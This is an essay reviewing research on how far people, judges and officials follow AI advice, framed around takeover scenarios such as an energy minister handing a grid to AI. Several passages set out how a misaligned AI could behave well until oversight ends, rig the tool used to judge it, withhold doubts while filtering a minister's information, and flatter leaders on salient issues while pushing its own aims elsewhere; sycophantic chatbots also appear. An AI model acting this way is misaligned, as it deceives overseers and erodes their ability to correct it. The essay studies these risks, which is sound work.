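In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online. Some of them advised others, and GPT-5 advised the rest. Everyone received feedback. Over all five questions, people ended up with the AI's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human adviser's 65 per cent of the time. These figures include questions on which the adviser and the participant agreed from the start. When they disagreed on the first question, participants still ended up with the AI's answer 83 per cent of the time, but with the human adviser's only 50 per cent of the time.

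In the strongest version of the claim, people learn to trust an AI through a long run of good results. Here they trusted it from the first question, and Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI is "lost rather than gained". That may be slightly too strong. By the fifth question, the AI with a perfect record won 90 per cent of disagreements, which was not a significant rise from 83 per cent on the first. But the AI had argued for the truth more often on the first question than on the fifth, and a comparison that corrected for this found a rise from 74 to 90 per cent. The human advisers gained almost nothing from a perfect record.

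This doesn't necessarily contradict Sam Altman's impression that people trust other people far more than they trust an AI. The human advisers were ordinary participants, and the researchers told them which answer to defend. About half the time, it was an answer they had rejected themselves. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's and used mathematics far less. An energy minister choosing between an AI and the ministry's chief engineer would be comparing the AI with an expert. The people receiving advice also weren't told whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Nearly all of those with an AI guessed correctly, but about half of those with a human thought they were talking to an AI.

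People may rate an AI adviser highly without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people judged AI advisers more trustworthy than human ones but did not donate differently after talking to them.

### Advice about people's own lives

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied decisions that people faced in their own lives. They asked 2,302 people, a representative sample of the UK population, to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 76 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

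In the control group, where people had only chatted about hobbies, 60 per cent also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. It seems that most people will report having taken a chatbot's suggestion even about a hobby such as gardening, and that discussing a real problem raises the share by 16 points.

The results give little support to critics who would expect people to become choosier as the stakes rise. The researchers had a language model rate how consequential each piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. They found no clear link between these ratings and whether people said they had followed the advice, and more than 60 per cent said they had followed even high-stakes advice. People with the most serious problems followed the advice least often, but 62 per cent of them still did.

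One reason for caution is that the researchers relied on people's own accounts of what they did, and people may say they followed advice because they think that is the expected answer. Most of the problems were also not very serious. Participants steered the conversation themselves, so the chatbot may often have recommended what they already wanted to do. If someone tells a chatbot that she is thinking of leaving her job and it says she should, she is hardly deferring to it by leaving. But this can't fully explain the results, because people were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them.

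People followed the advice with little evidence that it was good for them, even though the researchers had told them to treat it with caution. At the follow-up, those who had discussed a problem scored no better on measures of well-being than those who had discussed a hobby. This suggests that an adviser does not need to be brilliant for people to follow it on personal matters.

Following an AI's suggestion about a job is far from letting it run one's career. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour closer to handing over control. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025, based on whether the conversations could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that ought to reflect their values. A conversation counted as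 severe in the last category only if the user was handing over many decisions in different parts of life.

The most common severe type, which concerned false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as the chatbot had written them and immediately came back for the next instruction. One group asked it questions like "should I shower or eat first". Users who handed over moral judgements or decisions rarely pushed back in those conversations.

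Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what happened next. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, they found signs, such as regret over a message the AI had drafted, that people had acted against their own values. The true figure is probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to complain.

These tiny percentages are compatible with the 76 per cent that Luettgau and colleagues report. People often follow a single piece of advice but rarely hand over their decisions in general, roughly as the critics would expect. But the percentages are low partly because Sharma and colleagues divided by all conversations, about 40 per cent of which were about software development, where there is usually no personal decision to hand over. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, around 8 per cent showed at least moderate potential for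 one of the three problems. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average, so at least some people seem to like being told what to do.

### Why a transfer of power is different

None of the people in these studies gave up any power. In the puzzle experiments, the most anyone lost by following a wrong answer was 20 cents and a lottery entry, and they could close the chat window and think for themselves on the next question. People who took advice about their careers or relationships had more at stake, but they too could ignore the chatbot the next day. The results therefore don't show what people do when advice threatens their money or convictions, or whether they could still stop relying on AI advice after years of doing so.

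The puzzle experiments also kept participants from checking the advice elsewhere, which a cautious person would do first. Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so, and Shaw and Nave gave their online participants a similar instruction. This makes sense in an experiment, but it leaves people with only the adviser and their own knowledge. A minister can also ask engineers, lawyers and rival departments, at least until dependence on the AI sets in.

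The biggest difference between a transfer of power and the puzzles is feedback. An energy minister whose AI forecasts electricity demand learns by evening whether that day's forecast was right. Suppose the AI has made 1,000 forecasts without a serious error. A common statistical rule of thumb, dividing three by the number of trials, gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of serious errors is below 0.3 per cent. That is excellent evidence about the forecasts, but the AI made all of them while the control room was open, so they don't show how it would perform with the control room closed.

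The forecasts do not help the minister work out whether the AI is misaligned, either, because a misaligned AI that wanted the control room closed would have good reason to forecast well until then. If an aligned AI would produce the same 1,000 forecasts, a minister who began by thinking there was a one in ten chance of misalignment should still think so after the last of them. But some people switched away from answers they had been 95 per cent sure of after only four good results, which suggests that the minister will feel much safer by then.

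A trial run would provide some of the missing feedback. The AI could operate one district for a year while the engineers stay at their desks. If it is incompetent, its mistakes will probably show up while someone can still correct them. A trial is less useful if the AI behaves well only while the engineers are there. In that case, the feedback that would have changed the minister's mind arrives after the control room has closed, when it may be too late to reopen it.

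Neither puzzle experiment matches the minister's position, which combines very high stakes with no feedback on the question that matters. Shaw and Nave raised the stakes and gave feedback at the same time, while Jones and colleagues gave feedback without raising the stakes. High stakes might lead the minister to take more care, for instance by commissioning an independent review, but they might make little difference if the minister cannot tell good advice from bad.

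The source of the feedback also matters. Jones and colleagues supplied it themselves, and it was always true, whereas in *AI 2027* the Oversight Committee judges Agent-5 partly by the results of a tool that Agent-5 has rigged. People may also misread accurate bad news. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who had watched the adviser get everything wrong thought it about as likely to be making honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to be following instructions to mislead them (5.9). The researchers had in fact instructed it to mislead them. An official who mistakes sabotage for an honest error will ask the developer for a fix and keep using the system, roughly as OpenBrain's leaders do when the first warning signs appear.

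## Measuring how often people reject advice that conflicts with their interests or identity

The puzzle experiments couldn't test the critics' prediction that people reject advice that requires them to give something up. Researchers have come closer to testing it in experiments where people decide how much money to keep, and in studies of judges, who are free to ignore the recommendations they receive from algorithms.

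### When good advice costs money

In one experiment, Maier and colleagues told people they might win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. Of the 572 participants, about 423 made this decision and the rest served as human advisers. Some decision-makers first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Decision-makers rated the AI 5.6 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the human advisers 4.4, and they found the AI more convincing. But average planned donations were similar across the groups: £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice.

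These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a real effect. The results are compatible with AI advice lowering donations by up to about £10 or raising them by up to about £1.

People evidently can trust an adviser without changing what they do. But the participants had little to resist here, because the AI affirmed their existing plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers, and never challenged them outright. When the researchers put the decision directly to the model, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, though, it suggested an average of £36.70 when it named a figure, almost the same as the human advisers. The experiment therefore doesn't show what people would do if an AI pressed them to give the whole prize away.

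Other experiments do find that advice about sharing changes behaviour. In *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, Babin and Chauhan (2026) studied three classic games in which players can cooperate or act in their own interest. Players were more generous and cooperative when the advice came from a human than when it came from an AI, and they would pay more for the human advice. The experiment was run in 2024 or earlier, so the AI was much weaker than ChatGPT-5.5.

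In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Some first read a short text encouraging them to report honestly or to exaggerate. The researchers later picked some participants and paid them 50p for each point reported, so someone who rolled a 2 and reported a 6 stood to gain £2. Nobody could check individual rolls, but honest reports would average 3.5. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) describes an earlier experiment of the same kind with an older language model.

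| Average reported roll | No advice | AI advice to be honest | AI advice to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiment, with GPT-2 | 4.22 | 4.22 | 4.99 |
| Later experiment, with GPT-J | 3.98 | 4.00 | 4.59 |

People followed advice that earned them money but ignored honest advice, which cost them money. Honest advice could have reduced exaggeration, since people who received no advice already exaggerated by half a point or more. People responded the same way to advice written by humans, and telling them whether a human or an AI had written the advice made no difference.

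The critics would predict this, although the sums were small and both models were primitive by today's standards. People also learn nothing new from advice to be honest. The advice to lie seems to have worked mainly as an excuse. In the later experiment, people who had read it rated the justifiability of exaggerating at 41 out of 100, compared with 28 among people who had read the advice to be honest.

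People accept advice that costs them money when they can't see the cost. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered investors two funds that tracked the same index. The fees made one fund worse whatever the market did, but this was hard to work out. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by 23.6 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by 29.3 points. The chatbot's influence was no weaker when investors knew that it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. Human advisers working for a commission also steered people towards the worse fund, but less effectively.

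These investors acted against their interests, but they didn't see that the advice would harm them, so they aren't examples of people knowingly accepting harmful advice. People's resistance to harmful advice protects them only when they can recognise the harm. An energy minister advised to abolish the ministry sees the harm at once, but one advised to let the grid AI approve its own software updates may see only a saving.

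### Flattery, shared values and tailored arguments

An adviser that always agrees with people can't persuade them to do something they weren't already inclined to do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether a flattering AI pushes people further in the direction they already favour. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, sharing $3 with a stranger or judging a government policy. In each task, people said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or went straight to their decision.

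The chatbot was sycophantic, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without the chatbot, their average choices were about one standard deviation apart (a measure of how much choices typically vary). The chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Most of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. The effect was about as large in moral tasks as in others.

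So people do not simply take the advice that suits them. They seem to have noticed the arguments against their leaning even when the chatbot gave those arguments less space. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more flattering, it raised the share supporting people's leaning to 77 per cent, and their choices no longer differed detectably from those of people who had no chatbot. The AI in the donation experiment may have left donations unchanged for a similar reason. But people can give up a leaning they have just formed about a $3 game much more easily than a political conviction or a job.

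An adviser could also use what people care about to argue for something they would otherwise reject. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers, after giving them a questionnaire about their values. In one example, someone who puts family first has to choose between a promotion and more time with their children. The first adviser recommends family time because being there is how parents care for their children. The second recommends it because turning down the promotion leaves the person free for a bigger offer later. The third recommends the promotion because the extra money is how the person will care for their children.

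In 40 per cent of cases, people said they would rather ask the third kind of adviser, which argued from their values for the other option. They chose the first kind in 31 per cent and the second in 29 per cent. If an adviser has to recommend something unwelcome, it may help to present it as what the person's own values require. However, Park and colleagues recorded which adviser people wanted to ask, not whether they followed its advice. They also used the questionnaire to infer which option people would favour, so some may have preferred the other option all along.

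The second half of the experiment supports the critics more directly. Park and colleagues described new situations, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates, and asked people which of the advisers they would use, if any. People refused all three in 12 per cent of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, but in 38 per cent when it would act for them in the same situations. They refused in 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to check. Those with the strongest preferences among their values refused drafting help most often, in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for those with the weakest. So people who would consult an AI won't always let it act for them. But they were still willing to let one act in 62 per cent of the hypothetical cases where that was the choice, having seen at most eight of its replies.

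Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, all reasonable choices. An AI then argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance. For half the participants, it tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values without changing its recommendation or its evidence. In that group, 59.2 per cent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent of the others. People who received tailored arguments did not rate the AI as more correct or more trustworthy, but they said it had influenced them more. Matching the AI's conversational style to people's personalities had no reliable effect.

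Whether or not the AI tailored its arguments, people who disagreed with it most at the start moved furthest towards its ranking, yet were less inclined to think it was right. They moved further partly because they had more room to move. When Rahman and colleagues measured movement as a share of the distance available, people who had started far from its ranking moved about as much as those who had started close. So people's initial disagreement lowered their opinion of the advice without making them noticeably harder to move.

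This suggests that people may follow an AI even when they doubt it. But participants had nothing to lose by reordering three stocks. The tailored arguments also count as persuasion rather than reliance.

### Judges who ignore the algorithm

Courts in the United States have for years used risk scores, which estimate how likely defendants are to miss a court date or be arrested again if the judge releases them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a formula used in Dane County, Wisconsin, that combines three such scores with some local policy choices to recommend either cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money to be released, or release without payment. The judge then decides. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recounts how the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing, reasoning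 that judges remain free to decide how much weight to give them.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research from 2010 to 2025, found that judges often override algorithmic scores, which have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often override good advice too. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

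These judges overrode an adviser that was better than most of them, contrary to the strongest version of the claim. They may have done so partly because, like the people in the puzzle experiments who received no feedback, they couldn't see their mistakes. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so a judge who detains someone never finds out whether it was necessary.

But we should be careful about applying this evidence to a very capable AI, because risk scores are not very accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools used before trial. When given one defendant who later missed court or reoffended and another who did not, the tools rated the first as riskier about 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most are simple formulas based on a few recorded facts, such as age and past convictions. A judge can also see remorse or a gang tattoo,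 and may want to punish or deter as well as predict. Many overrides may therefore have nothing to do with a judge's own interests or identity.

Override rates are also hard to interpret without knowing what officials would have decided alone. A low rate can mean that they defer to the tool, or that they would have made the same decisions without it. Suppose a judge would match a tool's recommendation in 60 cases out of 100 without seeing it, and does so in 70 after seeing it. The judge looks independent, overriding 30 per cent of recommendations. Yet if seeing a recommendation never made the judge decide against it, the tool changed ten of the 40 decisions that would otherwise have differed from its recommendations. Now suppose caseworkers follow a tool in 95 cases out of 100 but would have made the same decision in 94 of them anyway. They look obedient, but on the same assumption the tool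 changed only one of the six decisions that would otherwise have differed.

Comparing how officials treat the same recommendation in different cases is more informative. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a risk tool, describes earlier research on a tool that Kentucky introduced to reduce the use of bail. Judges ignored its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The tool widened the racial gap in releases without increasing the number of releases. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same score. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) reports similar findings from Cook County, Illinois, where decisions to raise a defendant's predicted risk were correlated with race.

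Researchers call it selective adherence when officials accept an algorithm's output if it fits a stereotype or an existing belief, and override it if it doesn't. The figures from Kentucky and Virginia fit that description, but they can't show the judges' reasons, and judges may have seen something in a case that the records left out. Selective overriding isn't always harmful. Virginia's tool treated youth as a sign of risk, which would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges systematically departed from it.

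Caseworkers can catch genuine errors too. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied staff who screen calls to a child-abuse hotline with the help of a risk score. After the staff began using the tool, their decisions moved closer to its assessments. But a technical fault sometimes made the tool show the wrong score, and staff were less likely to follow it in those cases. The callers' accounts presumably gave them something to compare with the score, which an energy minister would lack if the AI were their only source of information about the grid.

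### When following advice protects the official

When officials have more at stake personally, they may follow advice more often, depending on what it recommends. The best evidence comes from elected judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterward. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so the extra compliance did little for public safety.

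These judges had more to lose than usual and followed the algorithm more. Detention was probably the safe choice for them, because voters are more likely to hear about a defendant who commits a crime while on release than about one who was jailed unnecessarily. The finding covers only recommendations to detain, and the same judges might have become less willing to follow recommendations to release.

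A recommendation can also make a risky choice safer for the person making it. Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared judges' bail decisions with and without algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright argues that this is consistent with judges facing less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm had recommended it. If so, the advice changed the judges' own risks as well as their beliefs about the defendant.

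One experiment suggests that people are punished less for selfish behavior if they were advised to behave that way. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let participants spend their own money to punish others who had behaved selfishly. Participants punished selfish people less if they had received advice to be selfish than if they had received no advice, and more if they had ignored advice to be generous. Participants held people who followed selfish advice more responsible when it came from an AI than when it came from a human, but didn't punish them more severely.

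The energy minister could face the same incentives. If the grid fails after the minister signs the order, the minister can say that an AI with an excellent record recommended it. The minister would have no such defence if a blackout followed a decision to reject the advice. The minister might therefore sign despite private doubts, even if nobody offered a benefit or made a threat.

None of the judges in these studies had to decide whether to let an algorithm take over bail hearings. Protection from blame is valuable mainly to officials who expect to stay in office and answer for what happens. So it gives the minister a reason to sign an order closing the control room, but much less reason to sign one abolishing the minister's own job.

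## Judging how politicians and officials treat unwelcome advice

A judge who overrides an algorithm decides what happens to one defendant. Ministers, heads of government and senior officers would have to approve putting an AI in charge of an electricity grid or an army. They have public positions to defend, and most can choose whose advice they hear. But their job is supposed to include using accurate information, so they might be better than other people at accepting facts they dislike.

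### Danish councillors and the two schools

In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) tested whether politicians can correctly interpret evidence that contradicts their views. In November 2014 they emailed a survey to all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 answered. The councillors first said how far they preferred public services to private ones. Danish councils argue about this constantly because they decide what to outsource. Later, some of the councillors saw made-up figures for two schools. At the first, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 were not, and at the second, 47 were satisfied and 9 were not. The first school has more satisfied parents, but the second has a higher satisfaction rate, at 84 per cent against 77.

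Some councillors saw the schools labelled A and B. In these groups, and in a parallel test about road maintenance, 73 to 77 per cent picked the better performer, and their views on public services made no difference. Other councillors saw the same numbers under the labels "public" and "private". Of these, 84 to 98 per cent answered correctly when the figures best fitted their views, but only 38 to 61 per cent did when the figures most contradicted them. The lowest of these scores is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The effect was statistically clear in three of the four versions. Ordinary Danes who took the same survey two years later showed much the same bias.

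In a further test, the councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries. Some saw results for one kind of injury and others for three or five, with about the same gap between the providers. Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to weaken the effect of people's attitudes, but when the private provider was better, attitudes mattered more with five sets of results than with one. (When the public provider was better, the extra results made no clear difference.) The extra evidence mostly helped people who already favoured the private provider. The published estimates imply that it raised the share of right answers from 77 to 92 per cent among the strongest supporters of private provision. Among the strongest supporters of public provision, the share went from 50 to 42 per cent, which is probably just chance.

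If energy ministers judge an AI's track record the same way, another thousand accurate forecasts may reassure those who like automation but do little for those who dislike it. The bias could also speed up a transfer of power to AI, because a minister who had campaigned on automating the grid would notice success in the trial results more readily than failure.

The councillors, though, had no stake in their answers and knew that the figures were fictitious. They also had to work out the percentages themselves, without advice, whereas an AI would tell them which school did better. That would leave less room to misread the numbers, but councillors could still distrust the AI. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, also expect evidence to change politicians' minds eventually, since few in Denmark could deny something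 unambiguous for years and stay credible, but a single survey can't test that.

### Why Brazilian mayors acted on research

Politicians in Brazil did act on evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national association of municipalities at its convention for mayors. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38 per cent of them came. When the researchers surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later, 32 per cent of municipalities in the comparison group were sending such letters. A mayor's attendance raised the chance that the municipality sent them by 10 percentage points.

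The session led about one in ten of the mayors who attended to change policy. Most of the invited mayors stayed away, so that is about four policy changes per 100 invitations. This is still impressive for a 45-minute session, but the letters were cheap and easy to send, and many municipalities already used them. No mayor had to give up any authority to adopt them. Mayors who could not run again were as likely to adopt them as those who could, so the hope of re-election doesn't seem to explain the result.

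Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked just as well. If so, the mayors were relying on an organisation they trusted. The takeover claim depends on this kind of reliance, but the mayors had little reason to resist the advice in this case.

In a separate experiment, the same researchers offered 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, the results of studies on programmes for young children. The officials were willing to pay about $36 on average to see a result, using lottery tickets the researchers had given them. Those who saw one generally moved their estimates towards it, whether it was better or worse than they had expected, though about a quarter did not change their estimates.

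*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found a bias towards good news. It surveyed 162 people at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, including programme officers and mid-level ministry staff as well as aid workers and researchers. Each person estimated how well a development programme worked, saw randomly varied study results, and then estimated again. People changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Together, these two errors could leave them expecting effects almost 10 per cent larger than someone who had updated correctly from the same starting point. They were also overconfident, with a range of likely effects that was 31 per cent too narrow. The government officials began more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, despite being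 less familiar with the programmes, but they handled the new evidence no worse.

Senior politicians often have no time to read studies and depend on briefings from mid-level officials. An energy minister's staff could therefore mislead the minister even if the AI had reported every trial honestly. They might give the successful trials more weight than the one in which the AI cut power to a hospital, and treat a month-long trial in one district as nearly as informative as a year-long trial in ten. Overconfidence seems common in defence and foreign policy too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found them "overwhelmingly overconfident". Overconfidence could lead a general to override good advice from an AI, or to put the AI in charge of a drone fleet after a few successful exercises.

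The Danish and Brazilian results are fairly easy to reconcile. Outsourcing divides Danish politicians, and councillors could tell from the label on a school which answer their own side would want. Similar councillors read the same numbers well when the labels were neutral. A Brazilian mayor could not tell from a reminder letter which side to take. How officials respond to a plan to automate something may therefore depend a lot on whether they see it as a technical improvement or as a political question. An order to let an AI run the grid could begin as a technical improvement and become a political question as soon as a union objects.

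Even the Danish councillors only had to admit a fact that was awkward for their side. None of the politicians in these experiments received advice to give up their own powers, and such advice would presumably meet more resistance than an unwelcome figure about schools.

### When a leader already has a policy

Intelligence agencies have long experience of telling leaders things they don't want to hear. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that leaders need good intelligence but often dislike getting it. One reason is political, since leaders find it easier to win support for a policy that seems to have many benefits and few costs. Another is psychological, since leaders whose decisions may get people killed want to believe that the right choice is clear. Accurate intelligence tends to make both harder by revealing costs and uncertainties.

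The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a summary of an article by Jervis, adds that a leader's doubts can spread to the people carrying out a policy and doom it before it starts. So leaders may have a sensible reason not to want to hear doubts. Even good news can be unwelcome. The CIA told President Lyndon Johnson that other countries would not fall to communism if South Vietnam did, but he had justified his Vietnam policy by assuming they would.

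The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a useful example because the same agencies advised the same leaders on several questions at once, and only some of their answers supported the case for war. The summary below follows Jervis's account of four of those questions.

| Question | What the agencies concluded | What the Bush administration did |
|---|---|---|
| Did Saddam Hussein have active programmes for weapons of mass destruction? | Yes, which was wrong | Used the conclusion to argue for war |
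| Was he working with al-Qaeda? | No, which was accurate | Pressed the agencies to change their view, and often contradicted them |
| Would Iraq be easy to rebuild after an invasion? | No, because resistance might continue and rival groups would struggle to cooperate | Ignored the warnings and often said the opposite |
| Was he hard to deter? | They said little about it | Argued that he was |

The administration accepted the one conclusion that suited it and rejected the other two, which turned out to be better. Vice President Dick Cheney had once recognised that removing Saddam could throw Iraq into chaos, but according to Jervis, he had convinced himself by the time of the war that it would not.

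Jervis finds similar behaviour under other presidents. Bill Clinton's administration, for example, wanted to restore the ousted Haitian president Jean-Bertrand Aristide and resented analysts calling him unstable. But Jervis also says the available evidence falls far short of a full inventory, so we can't tell how often leaders quietly accepted a warning and dropped a plan.

In the Iraq and Haiti cases, the unwelcome advice gave leaders reasons to hesitate over something they wanted to do. A misaligned AI seeking control would mostly give them reasons to go ahead. It could also sound more confident than an honest adviser, because it wouldn't need to mention the risks. The cases weaken the argument that truthful AI assistants would protect leaders by warning them where things are heading. A president committed to automating the army might disregard such a warning, as the Bush administration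 disregarded the warnings about rebuilding Iraq. But the Iraq case doesn't show leaders following an adviser because of its record, since the administration took the agencies' advice only where it helped the policy.

A leader's commitment to a decision can also stop other people from checking the evidence for it. Jervis suspects that analysts stopped examining the evidence carefully once they saw that their governments were set on overthrowing Saddam. One important source, known as Curveball, had invented his testimony about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. When an agent questioned the use of his information, the agent's boss replied that the war would happen "regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". Engineers who know that the minister will sign the grid order anyway may not examine the trial results carefully either.

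### Would an AI be just another adviser?

Two participants in a 2026 online debate about AI persuasion disagreed about whether AI advisers would have more influence than human ones. The sceptic expected AI advisers to be in much the same position as today's technical advisers. Those advisers are often biased, for instance by exaggerating the threats their own field deals with, and politicians sometimes trust them too much and sometimes too little. This causes problems, but democracies have survived it. The sceptic asked what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that a human adviser could not, and also expected developers to control what their models say on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned.

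The other participant answered that an AI might not need to be especially persuasive, because it would be an assistant, an analyst and an information filter at once. It would summarise the documents and conversations that a minister had no time for, and it would have earned trust by being visibly right on many subjects. On this view, biased human advisers have done limited damage because each could influence only a few decision-makers, who still did the important thinking themselves. Those decision-makers asked whether a claim was true and what the adviser stood to gain, and they talked to people who disagreed. An AI could take over much of that work too. It might, for example, lead a minister to distrust or dismiss a particular human adviser, and many small decisions like this could add up to a catastrophe.

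The two turned out to have been imagining AI systems of different capability. The sceptic had in mind systems between Agent-4 in *AI 2027* and the model before it, and the other participant had in mind systems between Agent-4 and Agent-5. The sceptic agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to the more capable systems on every question of strategy, but objected to calling this persuasion, because the leaders would be relying on the AI's competence. By the end, the two mostly agreed that reliance was the danger.

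The comparison with technical advisers is reassuring partly because governments have many of them, with different biases. A finance ministry tends to exaggerate costs, generals tend to exaggerate threats, and each has reason to point out the other's mistakes. Suppose five advisers each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw in the order to automate the grid. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about three times in 10,000. If the five are instead copies of one AI model that make the same mistakes, the chance is 20 per cent. Human advisers are never fully independent, and American and British intelligence agencies made much the same mistake about Iraq's weapons. But the sceptic's argument holds only if at least some of the variety among advisers survives once every ministry uses AI.

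Human advisers are also easy to get rid of. Richard Helms, a former head of the CIA, said that he had been "the easiest man in Washington to fire" because he had no political, military or industrial base. An AI that ran the grid and wrote the ministers' briefings would have something like an industrial base, and removing it could be very disruptive. That dependence, however, would build up only after people had approved the first transfers of power.

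The point about filters is strong and applies to human organisations too. Before Colin Powell, the secretary of state, made the case against Iraq at the United Nations, Cheney's office gave him a draft full of wild accusations. Powell spent a lot of time rejecting them, and Jervis suspects that this made the remaining claims look more reasonable. Some of the agencies' doubts never reached him. Officials who checked the speech did not know that an important claim about dried biological agents came from a single source. Although Powell checked the material he received, his speech was almost entirely wrong.

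If an AI held back such doubts on purpose, though, it would be deceiving the minister, as with Konnikova's slanted summary. So the filter argument depends on deception as well as reliance.

The argument also assumes that leaders will keep trusting an AI that filters their information when they dislike what it tells them. The Bush administration had sources besides the CIA. Cheney's office took seriously informants from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted people to believe Saddam was pursuing weapons of mass destruction, even though the intelligence agencies discounted them. A president who dislikes an AI's advice could ask a different AI within minutes, or get the developer to adjust the current one. An AI trying to keep its influence would therefore do best to agree with the president on anything the president cares about, and push for what it wants on matters that bore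 the president, such as who approves the power grid's software updates.

Restrictions by developers would help if the AI is misaligned and the company is not. But a minister who asks the model whether AIs are safe would then get the company's answer, and the company may well have its own reasons to want the order signed.

### AI advice in government now

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. The system would also advise the boards of all federal bodies and government companies.

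In April 2026 the UAE government renamed its Ministerial Development Council the AI and Development Council. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*, the council reviews policies and laws, makes recommendations to the cabinet, and supervises the spread of AI through federal operations. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that the government aims to use agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, across half of government sectors and operations within two years.

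The UAE government launched a Cabinet AI Adviser in September 2026, as Al Amir (2026) reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*. It may be a new system, or the one announced in 2025 under another name. It is meant to support decisions and speed up the study and implementation of projects, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making*. Later that month the Executive Council of Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that AI tools "shaped discussion on key public programmes". The crown prince approved a nurseries project and an expansion of the emirate's "liveability" strategy.

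Politicians are usually glad to approve nurseries, so we can't learn much from the meeting about how they treat unwelcome advice. Giving an AI a seat in the cabinet doesn't prove that ministers rely on it, since they may use it mainly for second opinions, as the Swedish prime minister does. We would learn more from cases where the system and a minister disagreed about something the minister cared about, especially if the minister gave way and suffered politically for it.

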